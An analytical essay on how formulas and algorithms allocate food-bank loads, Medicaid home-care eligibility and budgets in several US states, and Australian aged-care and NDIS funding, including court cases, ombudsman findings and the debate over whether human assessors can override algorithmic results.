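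The formula calculated how many pounds of food each region should get. It treated a pound of potatoes and a pound of breakfast cereal as equal, and it did not account for what a food bank already had. Food banks also collect food from local farms and supermarkets, and the national office did not know what was in their warehouses, so a food bank near potato farms could wait weeks for its turn and then be offered more potatoes.

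In 2004 the charity brought together food bank directors, its own staff and several University of Chicago academics, including the economist Canice Prendergast, to design a replacement. Some directors distrusted the idea of a market. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), Prendergast recalls that John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan, told the group that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets.

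The system they introduced in 2005 kept the need formula but used it to hand out an artificial currency called shares. Food banks serving more poor people receive more shares. They can submit sealed bids for loads twice each weekday, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At the end of the day, the charity redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks according to need. A food bank can save shares, borrow them or join with another to bid for one load. It can also earn shares by auctioning its own surplus. A load that nobody wants can have a negative price, so that a food bank earns shares by taking it.

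This could help both rich and poor food banks. Suppose a city food bank and a rural one each have 100 shares. Supermarkets give the city food bank plenty of bread and vegetables, but it is short of cereal, which keeps well and is easy to serve. The rural one has few local donors and is short of everything. If a load of cereal sells for 90 shares and a load of potatoes for 10, the city food bank can buy cereal, and the rural one can buy potatoes and several other cheap loads. Under the queue, each would have taken whatever load came next.

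The actual bids followed much the same pattern. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the old system. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss in nutrition. He estimated that redistributing the food this way made it worth 21% more to the food banks, or about $115 million a year. Supply also grew, by roughly 100 million pounds a year according to his earlier account. Some of that growth may have had other causes, which can't be ruled out because no group of food banks stayed on the old system for comparison.

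The 21% measures revealed preference. Prendergast inferred the value of each kind of food from what food banks bid for it, so the figure relies on the assumption that their managers bid sensibly for the people they serve. It does not measure how many fewer people went hungry. A manager may prefer cereal because volunteers can store it easily, while families would rather have fresh milk. Those families still take what their local pantry gives them, unless it lets them choose from the shelves.

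## Home care in the United States: hours and eligibility set by formula

American states use formulas to decide who qualifies for home care under Medicaid, and many also use them to decide how much care each person gets. A person who gets too few hours usually has to rely on relatives, go without or move into an institution, whereas a household that gets the wrong food can sometimes trade it or buy something else.

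### A standard borrowed from the nursing home

Most Medicaid home care goes only to people who meet an "institutional level of care", meaning they need as much help as a nursing home or similar institution would provide. *Calculated Need*, a report by Osman and colleagues for the research and advocacy group Upturn, traces the standard to 1981, when Congress first let states run home care waivers. Disability activists wanted people to be able to leave institutions, and the Reagan administration wanted cheaper long-term care. Officials feared that people who would never enter a nursing home would accept help at home, so Congress restricted the waivers to those who would otherwise need an institution.

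Most people want home care and would rather not live in a nursing home. Their reluctance holds down demand for nursing home places, but states need some other way to limit home care.

Federal rules require a face-to-face assessment with standard questions, but each state defines the level of care for itself. Contractors turn the state's written criteria into an algorithm, and this can change the criteria. Missouri uses the same regulations for nursing homes and home care, but a nursing-home assessor can count help with stairs as a mobility need, while the interRAI question used for home care excludes stairs. The nursing-home tool also gives points for the therapy a person is supposed to receive each week, while the home care algorithm counts only sessions from the past seven days. A home care applicant whose therapy appointments were cancelled that week could therefore lose 3 of the 18 points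 he needs.

### New Jersey's rule, line by line

New Jersey's algorithm can be worked through by hand. It uses 11 questions from the interRAI Home Care assessment: eight on daily activities such as bathing, dressing, eating and using the toilet, two on cognition and one on communication. The state added a twelfth question on moving from one place to another, such as from a bed to a chair. For each daily activity, a rating of 1 means the applicant needs someone to set things up, 2 means supervision and 3 means limited physical help. An applicant qualifies by meeting any one of three descriptions, which Osman and colleagues call pathways.

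| Pathway | Daily activities | Cognition and communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rating of 3 or more in at least three areas | No requirement |
| 2 | Rating of 2 or more in three areas | Problems with daily decisions and short-term memory |
| 3 | Rating of 2 or more in three areas | Problems with daily decisions and making oneself understood |

Suppose a woman with a clear memory rates 3 on bathing, dressing and using the toilet, and 0 on everything else. She qualifies under the first pathway. If the assessor decides she only needs someone to stand by while she bathes, her bathing rating drops to 2 and she no longer qualifies. If she also had trouble with her short-term memory and daily decisions, she would qualify again under the second pathway. Cooking, shopping, housework, continence, pain and illness make no difference, because New Jersey doesn't use the questions about them.

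The same woman could easily fail to qualify in Washington, DC. The algorithm there awards up to 31 points, and applicants need at least 9. Any rating from 1 to 3 on a daily activity earns one point, so her three activities earn only 3. To qualify on those activities alone, she would need a rating of 5, for maximal assistance, on all three. DC is more generous than New Jersey to people who need a little help with many things. A man who needs someone to lay out his clothes and run his bath gets points for both in DC, while New Jersey would count neither.

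DC also leaves out every question in interRAI's cognition section. When advocates objected that the algorithm did not account for dementia, the agency replied that its questions about behaviour and abilities cover many of the symptoms. Of the 1,591 people it reassessed in roughly the first nine months, 14% lost home care because they did not meet the new standard.

New Jersey's rule also explains why the Missouri resident whose record Osman and colleagues tested in five jurisdictions did not qualify there. This person needed limited help with personal hygiene and with dressing the lower body, but only set-up help with bathing, walking and using the toilet. At most two activities reached a rating of 2, so the person could not qualify through any of the three pathways, whatever the answers on memory. The person was also incontinent, had severe pain and had survived a stroke. Under Nebraska's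 algorithm, which draws on 72 questions, the same answers counted as three limitations plus a medical condition, which was enough to qualify.

### Choosing how many people to cut

Missouri published the drafts of its eligibility algorithm, so outsiders could see how it arrived at its cutoff. In 2017 the legislature raised the score people needed to qualify for home care from 21 to 24 to save money. Officials worried that this was excluding people who ought to qualify and commissioned a new algorithm. Upturn and a legal aid group tested the first draft on a sample of assessments and found that up to 66% of current recipients would lose their care. Mercer, a consultancy, tested a later draft and put the figure at 19%. The state estimated that the final version, fully in force since October 2024, would cut off 8% to 9%, but did not audit it.

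Missouri seems to have revised its algorithm until it cut an acceptable percentage of people, but officials can't tell from that percentage whether those people could manage without care. The evidence from Osman and colleagues supports this criticism. They go too far, however, in arguing that every draft would have found a similar share of people eligible if determining eligibility were an objective task. A first draft can be bad, and designers find that out by testing it.

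Nebraska used similar discretion to protect people when it redesigned eligibility for older and physically disabled residents in 2020 and 2021. Its contractors told officials that more people qualified there than in five other states, and that it was up to the officials whether to "tighten it up". One official answered that they worried more about missing people who should qualify than about including people who should not, which is a legitimate choice, though an assessment can't settle which mistake is worse.

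### Arkansas: from a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

A person can qualify for home care and still get too little of it. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that used Resource Utilization Groups, a method researchers first developed to sort nursing-home residents by how much staff time they used.

The home care version sorts people into 23 groups. The software checks an applicant's answers against categories in a fixed order, starting with intensive rehabilitation and complex medical treatment, then cognitive and behavioural problems, and finally physical limitations alone. Within a category, it separates people by how much help they need with a few basic activities, such as eating and getting out of bed, and sometimes with tasks such as preparing meals. Arkansas assigned each group a fixed number of hours, and nurses could no longer add hours for someone they thought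 needed more.

Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week before the change. Afterward she was entitled to 32, although her condition had not improved. A small difference in a few ratings could move a person into another group and change their hours sharply. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who fought the system, has described one absurd rating, in which an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee.

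The lawsuits uncovered mistakes that recipients could not have found from the letters about their hours. The software miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The contractor had also installed a version that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. These were errors in implementing the method, and a state could fix them and still give Dobbs 32 hours.

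The 2018 ruling against the state rested on the lack of proper public notice, so it did not settle whether 32 hours was enough. Arkansas could adopt another formula if it followed the procedure, and it did so in 2019. A private contractor now assesses people, and the state works out hours from a table of standard times for each task. This is closer to how a family might count the help someone needs, but a standard time for a bath can still be too short for a person with stiff limbs.

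### Idaho's discarded records

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state fitted a statistical model to people's assessment answers and its past spending records to predict what each person's care should cost. When budgets fell, officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which the plaintiffs obtained the formula and had experts examine it.

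The budget tool's designers had discarded about two-thirds of their records because entries were missing or nonsensical. Discarding bad data is normal, but it can skew the results if the discarded records differ from the rest, for instance if people with complicated care have messier files. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process, which bars a state from taking away benefits arbitrarily.

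Cleaner records would not have solved everything, because a model trained on past spending also carries forward any past underfunding.

### Nebraska's case-mix index

Nebraska also uses a measure of cost to set budgets. In July 2025 it extended interRAI assessments to people with developmental disabilities, whose needs it had measured with an older questionnaire. The software places each adult in one of 33 groups. Each group has a case-mix index, the expected cost of serving a person in that group divided by the average cost. Someone with an index of 1.2 is expected to cost 20% more than average. *interRAI Assessment Information*, a page from Nebraska's Department of Health and Human Services, shows how the index determines a person's funding tier.

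| Funding tier | Adult groups | Case-mix index |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 to 4 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Intermediate | 5 to 20 | 0.76 to 1.23 |
| High | 21 to 29 | 1.24 to 1.50 |
| Advanced | 30 to 33 | 1.51 to 2.01 |

A fifth tier, for people with exceptional behavioural risks, depends on a separate review. A person at the top of the intermediate tier costs about 62% more to serve than one at the bottom, by the state's measure.

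Will Safranek was at the very top, with an index of 1.23, and moved down from the high tier. His father listed 49 issues and errors in the assessment. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the department corrected several answers, but the index stayed the same. Everyone in a group has the same index, so a correction changes a person's index only if it moves them into another group.

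Doug Straub, a 45-year-old man who cannot speak or walk and is fed through a tube, also dropped from high to intermediate. His scores for daily activities and cognition showed the most severe impairment possible, but his index was 1.06, barely above average. The assessor had marked wandering and verbal abuse as "not present". His father objected that Doug is physically incapable of either. The answers were accurate, and nobody has to stop Doug from wandering off. But a formula that predicts lower costs for people with fewer behavioural problems can produce a lower estimate for a man because he is too disabled to have those problems. Doug used to have an aide to himself at his day programme and now shares one with two other people. One day that week, he watched while the others bowled.

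InterRAI's researchers developed the groups partly by linking assessments to paid claims. This raises the same problem as the hospital model that used cost to stand in for illness. Parents' unpaid care produces no claims, so spending records may understate how much care people like Doug need. The index is also relative, so a person who costs the average amount would still score 1.0 if Nebraska halved every budget.

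### The Bessey lawsuit

Nicholas Bessey had received care at the high level for 14 years. In September 2025 the department notified his sister and guardian, Angela, that his level would be "Intermediate" and that it "has not changed". But according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), his annual budget fell from about $194,000 to $126,000. The notice included no dollar amount or explanation of the calculation.

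At the appeal hearing, Angela Bessey pointed out wrong answers about his medications, his health conditions, the unpaid help he received and even his race. The department upheld the cut because she had not shown that correcting any of them would change his funding. To show that, she would have needed to know how the answers determined his funding. According to the petition, the state never put those rules into its regulations, as its own law requires, and the secrecy denied him due process. Nebraska has since posted the table of tiers online with references to the research behind the groups. This weakens the charge of secrecy but doesn't address the complaint that the state never adopted the rules as regulations, which would have required a public hearing first.

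In a similar dispute in 2015, the state's highest court reversed the department's termination of services for a disabled girl after her mother challenged the criteria in its assessment form, according to Justia's summary of *Merie B. v. State*. The Bessey petition seeks to restore one family's funding and to stop Nebraska from using the current process until it adopts proper rules, while letting people whose funding rose keep the increase. The case appears to be still pending in the Lancaster County District Court.

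Angela Bessey fears that her brother may have to move into an institution, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. Federal protection against that outcome may be weakening. In August 2026 the US health department asked a court to strike rule language directing states to prioritise community care, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026).

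Other families have had little success with appeals. By the end of January 2026, 238 had appealed and the department had closed 107 cases. It upheld its decision in 61, and the other 46 were dismissed or withdrawn. No decision was reversed, although the department told Flatwater Free Press that some families withdrew after it adjusted the results before a hearing.

### What happened to everyone else

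These families do not represent everyone Nebraska reassessed. Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers 4,570 renewals up to May 2026. In these renewals, 53% of people stayed in the same tier, 24% moved up and 17% moved down. Most of the rest changed programmes or had no earlier tier to compare. More people moved up than down, which would be odd if the purpose was simply to cut budgets. However, the figures don't show whether total spending rose, because they cover tiers and not dollars.

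Under the old tool, 77% of reassessments left the tier unchanged, and an average of about 260 people a year moved down. Under the new one, 785 moved down in 11 months, which makes it hard to accept the department's conclusion that the two tools do not produce materially different outcomes. The department has a reasonable explanation for part of the increase. It used to reassess people mainly when their care team asked, and nobody had a reason to ask if the person's needs had fallen, so some of the cuts may be overdue corrections. But Straub's and Bessey's families say neither person's needs had changed, and the tier figures cannot show how many others are in the same position.

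In April 2026 Nebraska passed a law requiring training for assessors and a supervisor's review of any assessment that lowers a person's tier. In August the department announced a four-month outside review (Nebraska DHHS, *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation*). Advocates asked the governor to pause the cuts until the review was finished (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). On 31 August the department decided to choose an evaluator by open competition instead and gave no timetable (Nebraska DHHS, 2026, *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation*). By October the Disability Alliance of Nebraska wanted the governor to replace two senior health officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*).

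### Equal treatment within a fixed budget

Osman and colleagues think no version of these tools can be good. They want everyone who needs home care to get it. People would describe their own needs and, if resources ran short, choose which services to put first. They model this on Medicaid's benefit for people under 21, which provides home care to children who need it without a restrictive entry test. States defend formulas as fair. Nebraska's officials, for example, want people with similar abilities to get the same funding, whoever assesses them.

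Both sides can find support in *CMS Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Assessments of Individuals' Needs* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO interviewed officials and advocates in six states. Washington State's officials said that most people received the maximum hours before the state had a formula, and that hours afterwards were spread between the minimum and the maximum. Connecticut tested a formula and found people receiving more than their assessed needs indicated.

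This is decent evidence that formulas make decisions more consistent, but much weaker evidence that they make them more accurate. If most people in Washington got the maximum, assessors may have been too lenient, or the maximum may have been too low for most people's needs. A formula would spread out the hours in either case. GAO did not evaluate the tools, so its review cannot show which explanation is right.

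Human judgement has its own problems. Advocates in three of the six states told GAO that decisions made without a state formula varied between regions or insurance plans. Assessors can also have a financial interest in the result. A company that provides care gains by finding more need, while an insurer paid a fixed amount per member gains by enrolling people who need little care. One insurance plan admitted enrolling 1,740 people whose needs did not qualify them. Letting applicants describe their own needs would remove the assessor's bias, but applicants would still have their own reasons to exaggerate or understate them.

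Osman and colleagues make a stronger argument about budgets. Washington's formula sorts people by level of need, but the hours attached to each level can rise or fall with the state budget. A woman whose assessment stays the same could lose hours because tax revenue fell. Calling her hours "assessed need" both before and after the cut hides the shortfall. The state could instead tell her how many hours it estimates she needs and how many it will fund. She would get no more care, but she could dispute the estimate with an assessor and the funding with her legislators.

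A formula can also set the amount of care without dictating how it is used. In Minnesota, the formula sets the number of hours, based largely on activities such as eating and bathing, and the person then helps decide how to use them. Someone who would rather wash alone, even if slowly, and have help with cooking can arrange that within the total. This comes close to the choice that Osman and colleagues want people to have, although the state still decides the total.

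Advocates in two states also objected that a long and careful assessment ends up as a single score that suits the average person with similar answers. It fits people like Doug Straub worst. As a remedy, officials and advocates in one state agreed that the formula would still set the usual amount, but people with unusual circumstances could ask for another kind of assessment or an exception to the result.

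## Override and appeal: Australia's care assessments

Until 1 November 2025, assessors in Australia's home care programme for older people could replace a formula's result if they thought it gave someone too little money or too low a place in the queue. The government then removed that power and spent the next year arguing with clinicians, families and the Senate about whether to restore it.

### Five ways to change a result

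Older Australians can still challenge a result, but most of the ways of doing so change only the facts that go into the formula.

| Route | What happens | Whose opinion can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Someone fixes a wrong entry and the formula runs again | Nobody's |
| Reassessment | An assessor does a new interview and the same formula runs on the new answers | Nobody's directly, though a new assessor may rate the person differently |
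| Review | Another official reconsiders the decision | The reviewer's, if the law lets the reviewer depart from the formula |
| Escalation | The assessor refers the case to someone more senior, who may allow another method | The assessor's, if the senior official agrees |
| Override | The assessor or another authorised official replaces the result | That person's |

If an assessor wrongly recorded that a woman can dress herself, a correction may be all she needs. If every answer is right but the budget is still too small, a correction or a reassessment will probably produce the same budget. A review will too, if the reviewer has to apply the same rules to the same answers.

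None of the five lets an applicant's stated want change the result by itself. Even an override requires persuading a professional that the applicant needs something different.

### From the interview to a funding level

Assessors use a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide*, it covers the reason for the assessment, the help the person already has, their health and daily functioning, and other circumstances that affect the support they need. One algorithm then applies rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place the person in one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority. The department says it does not know of any AI being used in the assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the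 question*.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, criticises the order in which this algorithm considers a person's problems in a submission to a Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The algorithm gives heavy weight to physical independence at the start, so it may steer people who can move around and wash themselves towards lower funding before it considers their cognition. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower but unable to judge whether the water is too hot. He needs someone with him, yet the algorithm may treat him as independent. New Jersey's rule at least lowers the physical threshold for people with memory problems.

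She also objects that the algorithm never works out which services a person needs or what they would cost. It converts the assessment answers directly into a funding level, and the person then has to fit their care into that budget. She has heard of people whose budgets fell so far short of their needs that they felt they had to enter residential care, although they wanted to stay at home.

Her evidence on this point is mostly accounts from families, providers and assessors, which show how the algorithm can go wrong but not how often.

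On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results, EconoTimes reported. Reproducing a result would help a family decide what to challenge. If an expert entered the same answers and got a different level, the software would be at fault, as in Arkansas, where software miscoded cerebral palsy. If the expert got the same level, the family would have to argue that the rules were wrong.

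### Why almost nobody is urgent

Anyone can check the priority rules by hand, because they appear in section 87-5 of the Aged Care Rules and the Inspector-General of Aged Care sets out the points.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs urgent access to ongoing home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
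| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or a remote area | 1 |

A person with 5 or more points is classed as urgent, one with 4 as high priority, one with 2 or 3 as medium and anyone else as standard. People classed as urgent should receive care within a month. The estimated wait is six to seven months for medium priority and seven to eight for standard.

A non-Indigenous woman in Melbourne who has dementia, lives alone in a house she owns and needs help urgently would get 4 points: 1 for her dementia, 1 for living alone and 2 for the urgency. She couldn't get a fifth, because the remaining circumstances don't apply to her. Under the ordinary points, no securely housed, non-Indigenous person in a city can be classed as urgent, however ill they are. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were classed as urgent, or about one in a thousand.

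People with motor neurone disease now get all 5 points for the diagnosis alone, but someone with another illness that progresses just as fast still has to collect points in the usual way.

None of the points measures how many hours of care a person needs, which helps explain John Wilson's low priority. A man who lives with his wife also does not get the point for living alone, even if she is too frail to lift him. There is a case for putting isolated people first, but the rule assumes that anyone else in the house can help.

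The narrow definition of urgency also helps the government manage its budget. The Inspector-General points out that tighter criteria let the government take longer to release more places. A one-month target costs little to meet when it applies to so few people. This doesn't prove that officials chose the points for budgetary reasons.

When a place comes up, the person may at first get a "minimum service offer", under which the government pays 60% of the full budget until the rest becomes available. This takes ten weeks on average. By the end of March 2026, 53,718 people had received such an offer. They can see both the budget the government has calculated and the amount it is paying, but nobody later makes up the difference for those weeks.

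### How assessors lost the power to override

A Senate hearing later learned that, in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government had decided to remove the override, well over a year before the change took effect. Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what human assessors were for if they could not change the result, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Officials have also acknowledged that they did not consult anyone on the final version of the algorithm (Rintoul, *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*).

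In practice, the algorithm sets a person's classification level and "assessment delegates", staff with legal authority to sign off assessments, approve it. The decision is formally theirs. An official email of 14 October 2025, released among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), says that delegates approve people for services and "decide on the classification levels". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that assessors can depart from the funding level in a small set of pre-defined exceptions.

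Requests for review then rose nearly sixfold, according to Lauren Liao in Aged Care Guide. Some of this increase was to be expected, because the government had removed an override that let assessors fix a poor result the same day. Families now have to request a review instead. Press coverage will have encouraged others to apply. The increase therefore shows that the change moved work from assessors to families, but not that the algorithm makes six times as many mistakes.

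The department at first blamed wrong results on the information assessors had entered. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had "missed the point", as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reported. Both could be right about different cases. Assessors do make mistakes, and in 2026 the department added a way for them to correct data-entry errors after an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* observed that this leaves open whether the tool assigns the right level when the information is correct.

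On 2 July 2026, with support from several parties, the Senate passed a private member's bill to return decisions about support levels to human assessors. The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. On the same day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a different plan, under which assessment organisations could refer cases to the department if the tool had not captured someone's needs.

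### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman first investigated complaints about the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) criticised the investigation for not covering the algorithm itself. The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the two main reasons were that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not find out how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

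The report also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that, according to the Ombudsman, the department had introduced the tool without meaningfully assessing its risks.

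The department answered that it had tested the tool thoroughly, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This objection is fair because a later change to the scoring could give the same answers a different budget, even if trials had shown that assessors understood the questions.

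The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The report is therefore strong evidence that people lacked protection from a bad result, but much weaker evidence of how many needed it. Complaints can't show how many results were wrong, because families who receive too much money have no reason to complain. A better test would be to have experienced clinicians assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, then compare their assessments with the tool's. The government has announced an independent review of both the funding and priority algorithms, which could include such a test. The review's report is due in the first half of 2027.

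The Ombudsman's most contested recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. "Best interests" is broader than clinical need, and could cover a woman whose budget is adequate on paper but would force her to leave the town where her friends live. That wording would give a delegate a reason to consider what she wants, but would not require the delegate to agree with her.

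### The minister's defence

Rae accepted that the system "is not always getting it right" but said it was fairer, faster and more accurate than the one it replaced. He told the broadcaster ABC that the system had always had human oversight, because a person carries out every assessment before the information goes through a standardised process. The department told the Ombudsman that funding is limited and that standard rules are a way to share it consistently.

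The Weekly Times reports him as saying that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months in the old system. This compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. The Inspector-General cites medians for both periods: 14 days in 2020–21, 27 days in 2024–25 and 25 days in early 2026. On those figures, the typical wait is slightly shorter than in 2024–25 but much longer than in 2020–21.

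Rae also said that urgent packages were arriving in less than a month and high-priority ones in just over a month. In the first quarter of 2026, 1% of the places released went to people classed as urgent and 4.4% to people classed as high priority. Nearly all the rest went to people classed as medium or standard. Across Support at Home, the median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days, according to a government report released in April 2026.

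The queue for a place shrank by about a quarter in the first three months of 2026, to 100,191 people. More places and faster releases could explain the drop even if the algorithm had no effect. A standard formula may speed up the decision at the end of an interview, but letting assessors override it adds only a few minutes in the cases where they disagree, so speed is a weak reason for removing the override.

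Consistency is a better argument for the tool. Under a fixed formula, two people with the same answers get the same budget, whether they live in Perth or Sydney. But assessors still choose the answers. Many now conduct assessments by telephone, and several have told the Inspector-General that older people often understate how much help they need. If a man says he manages fine but struggles out of his chair, an assessor in the room can see this and record that he needs help. An assessor on the phone can't see it, so the formula may give another man with the same needs a different budget.

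### Escalation instead of override

In October 2026 the government legislated the referral plan that Rae had announced in July. From 11 January 2027, an assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department accepts that advice, the person can have what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". He says escalation and override are "importantly different".

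The Ombudsman's proposal would require the assessor to show only that the result was wrong for this person, whereas escalation requires the assessor to persuade the department that the tool cannot properly assess the person. For the man with dementia who can shower unaided, a delegate could reasonably refuse escalation because the tool includes questions on cognition and so is suitable for people with dementia, even if his budget is plainly too low. Whether escalation helps people like him will depend largely on how generously delegates read the test.

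The number of referrals could also be a problem. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year. If assessors referred 1% of them, the department would have about 5,000 cases to decide, or nearly 100 a week. A person would probably have to wait for that decision before joining the queue at the right level, unless the department let them start on the lower level.

The Inspector-General had already judged in July that the plan fell well short of a real override, and asked the government to give clinicians a real one by the end of 2026. In late November, a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). By then, the government had accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations. Rae said the department accepted the others at least in principle,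 but he has not adopted the override.

Older people cannot easily enforce their wishes themselves. The Aged Care Act gives them a right to make their own decisions and control their services, but its Statement of Rights places duties only on the companies and charities that provide care. Under a separate set of principles, the government should build a system that supports people to stay at home if they choose, but the principles specify no consequence if it doesn't.

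### Disability budgets from the I-CAN interview

Australia plans to calculate disability budgets in a similar way. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for more than 700,000 people. Its planners have traditionally judged whether each requested support was "reasonable and necessary". Under a 2024 amendment to the scheme's Act, an assessor would instead measure a person's support needs, and a formula that the minister sets in a legal instrument would convert the assessment into a total budget.

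The government chose an assessment interview called I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs). A trained assessor talks to the person about daily life, often for several hours, and rates how much support they need in each area and how often they need it. People would need fewer reports from doctors and therapists, which can be expensive. This should help applicants who cannot afford a good report.

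The ratings contain no prices, so the formula that converts them into dollars largely determines whether the budget is fair. Two people with identical ratings may face very different costs if one lives in a remote town or needs two workers at once to lift him safely. Under the 2024 amendment, people can spend much of their budget flexibly. Their wants would therefore affect how they use the money far more than how much they get, much as in Minnesota's home care programme.

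The strictest limits on human judgement appear in a leaked briefing for staff of the agency that runs the scheme, not in the 2024 amendment. According to a December 2025 report in Guardian Australia, a computer program would generate people's plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, would no longer be able to change a plan or restore funding, and could only send the person back for another assessment.

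A briefing records what officials intended at the time, and they may change their minds. The 2024 amendment keeps the decision to approve a plan open to review and allows for a replacement assessment. But a tribunal that has to use the minister's formula has little room to reach a different figure unless it finds something wrong with the assessment. It could accept an applicant's account of what she needs and still not grant the funding she asked for.

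The planned start date of mid-2026 had passed by August, when the Senate debated a further NDIS bill. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill was expected to pass that week with the support of the opposition Coalition. The bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. Critics doubted that the states would have replacement services ready in time. The forecast covers the whole package of cuts and does not show how much would come from I-CAN budgets. Still, it gives disabled people a reason to ask who will set the formula's dollar amounts, and whether those amounts will reflect the cost of support or a savings target.

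### Whether human judgement improves the result

Research on prediction gives the government some support. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. Unlike a tired or hurried expert, a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time.

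Those studies could score both methods against a known outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. Nobody has published a comparable test of Australia's aged care algorithm. Its funding levels follow rules that officials wrote, and no later event shows whether assigning someone level 4 was correct. So the research is a good reason to build and test formulas, but not to trust an untested one.

An expert who can override a formula also has a narrower task. She sees the formula's result first and has to spot the few cases in which it is badly wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk model to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Other information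 about the family seems to have helped them notice. An aged care assessor who has just spent an hour in someone's home also has information beyond the formula's result.

Discretion can also be unfair. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Bail hearings are very different from home care assessments, and Australian assessors may be fairer. But someone would have to check, because overrides that help people the assessor finds sympathetic would put others at a further disadvantage.

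Removing the assessor's override still leaves an advantage for families who argue well, which critics of discretion often worry about. Reviews also favour people who know they can ask for one, meet the deadline and write a good letter. The Inspector-General similarly says that formal complaints are hardest for people who are traumatised, unwell or without family support. An assessor with an override can raise the budget of a quiet person who would never have appealed. Pushy families may still get more from assessors than they should, so the fairer system is probably one that requires assessors to act on what they observe and write down their reasons.

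The government is also concerned about cost. Home care costs taxpayers about A$30,000 a year per person and residential care about A$123,000. If assessors used overrides to add A$10,000 a year to the budgets of 100 people, this would cost A$1 million a year, enough to support about 33 others at home. The overrides would pay for themselves if they kept 11 of the 100 out of residential care for the year, but whether they would is unknown. These figures are also averages, and people who receive overrides would probably cost more than average to support at home. If the total budget is fixed, the assessor's decision makes 33 people the assessor doesn't see wait longer in the meantime.

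An override could also let assessors lower budgets as well as raise them. That would give an applicant more to fear from an assessor who dislikes her, but if assessors can only raise budgets, spending will gradually increase and the government will have a reason to restrict the power again. The Ombudsman and the parliamentary committee made their recommendations mainly in response to people who got too little. One workable compromise would let assessors increase budgets at their discretion but require a second clinician to agree to any reduction.

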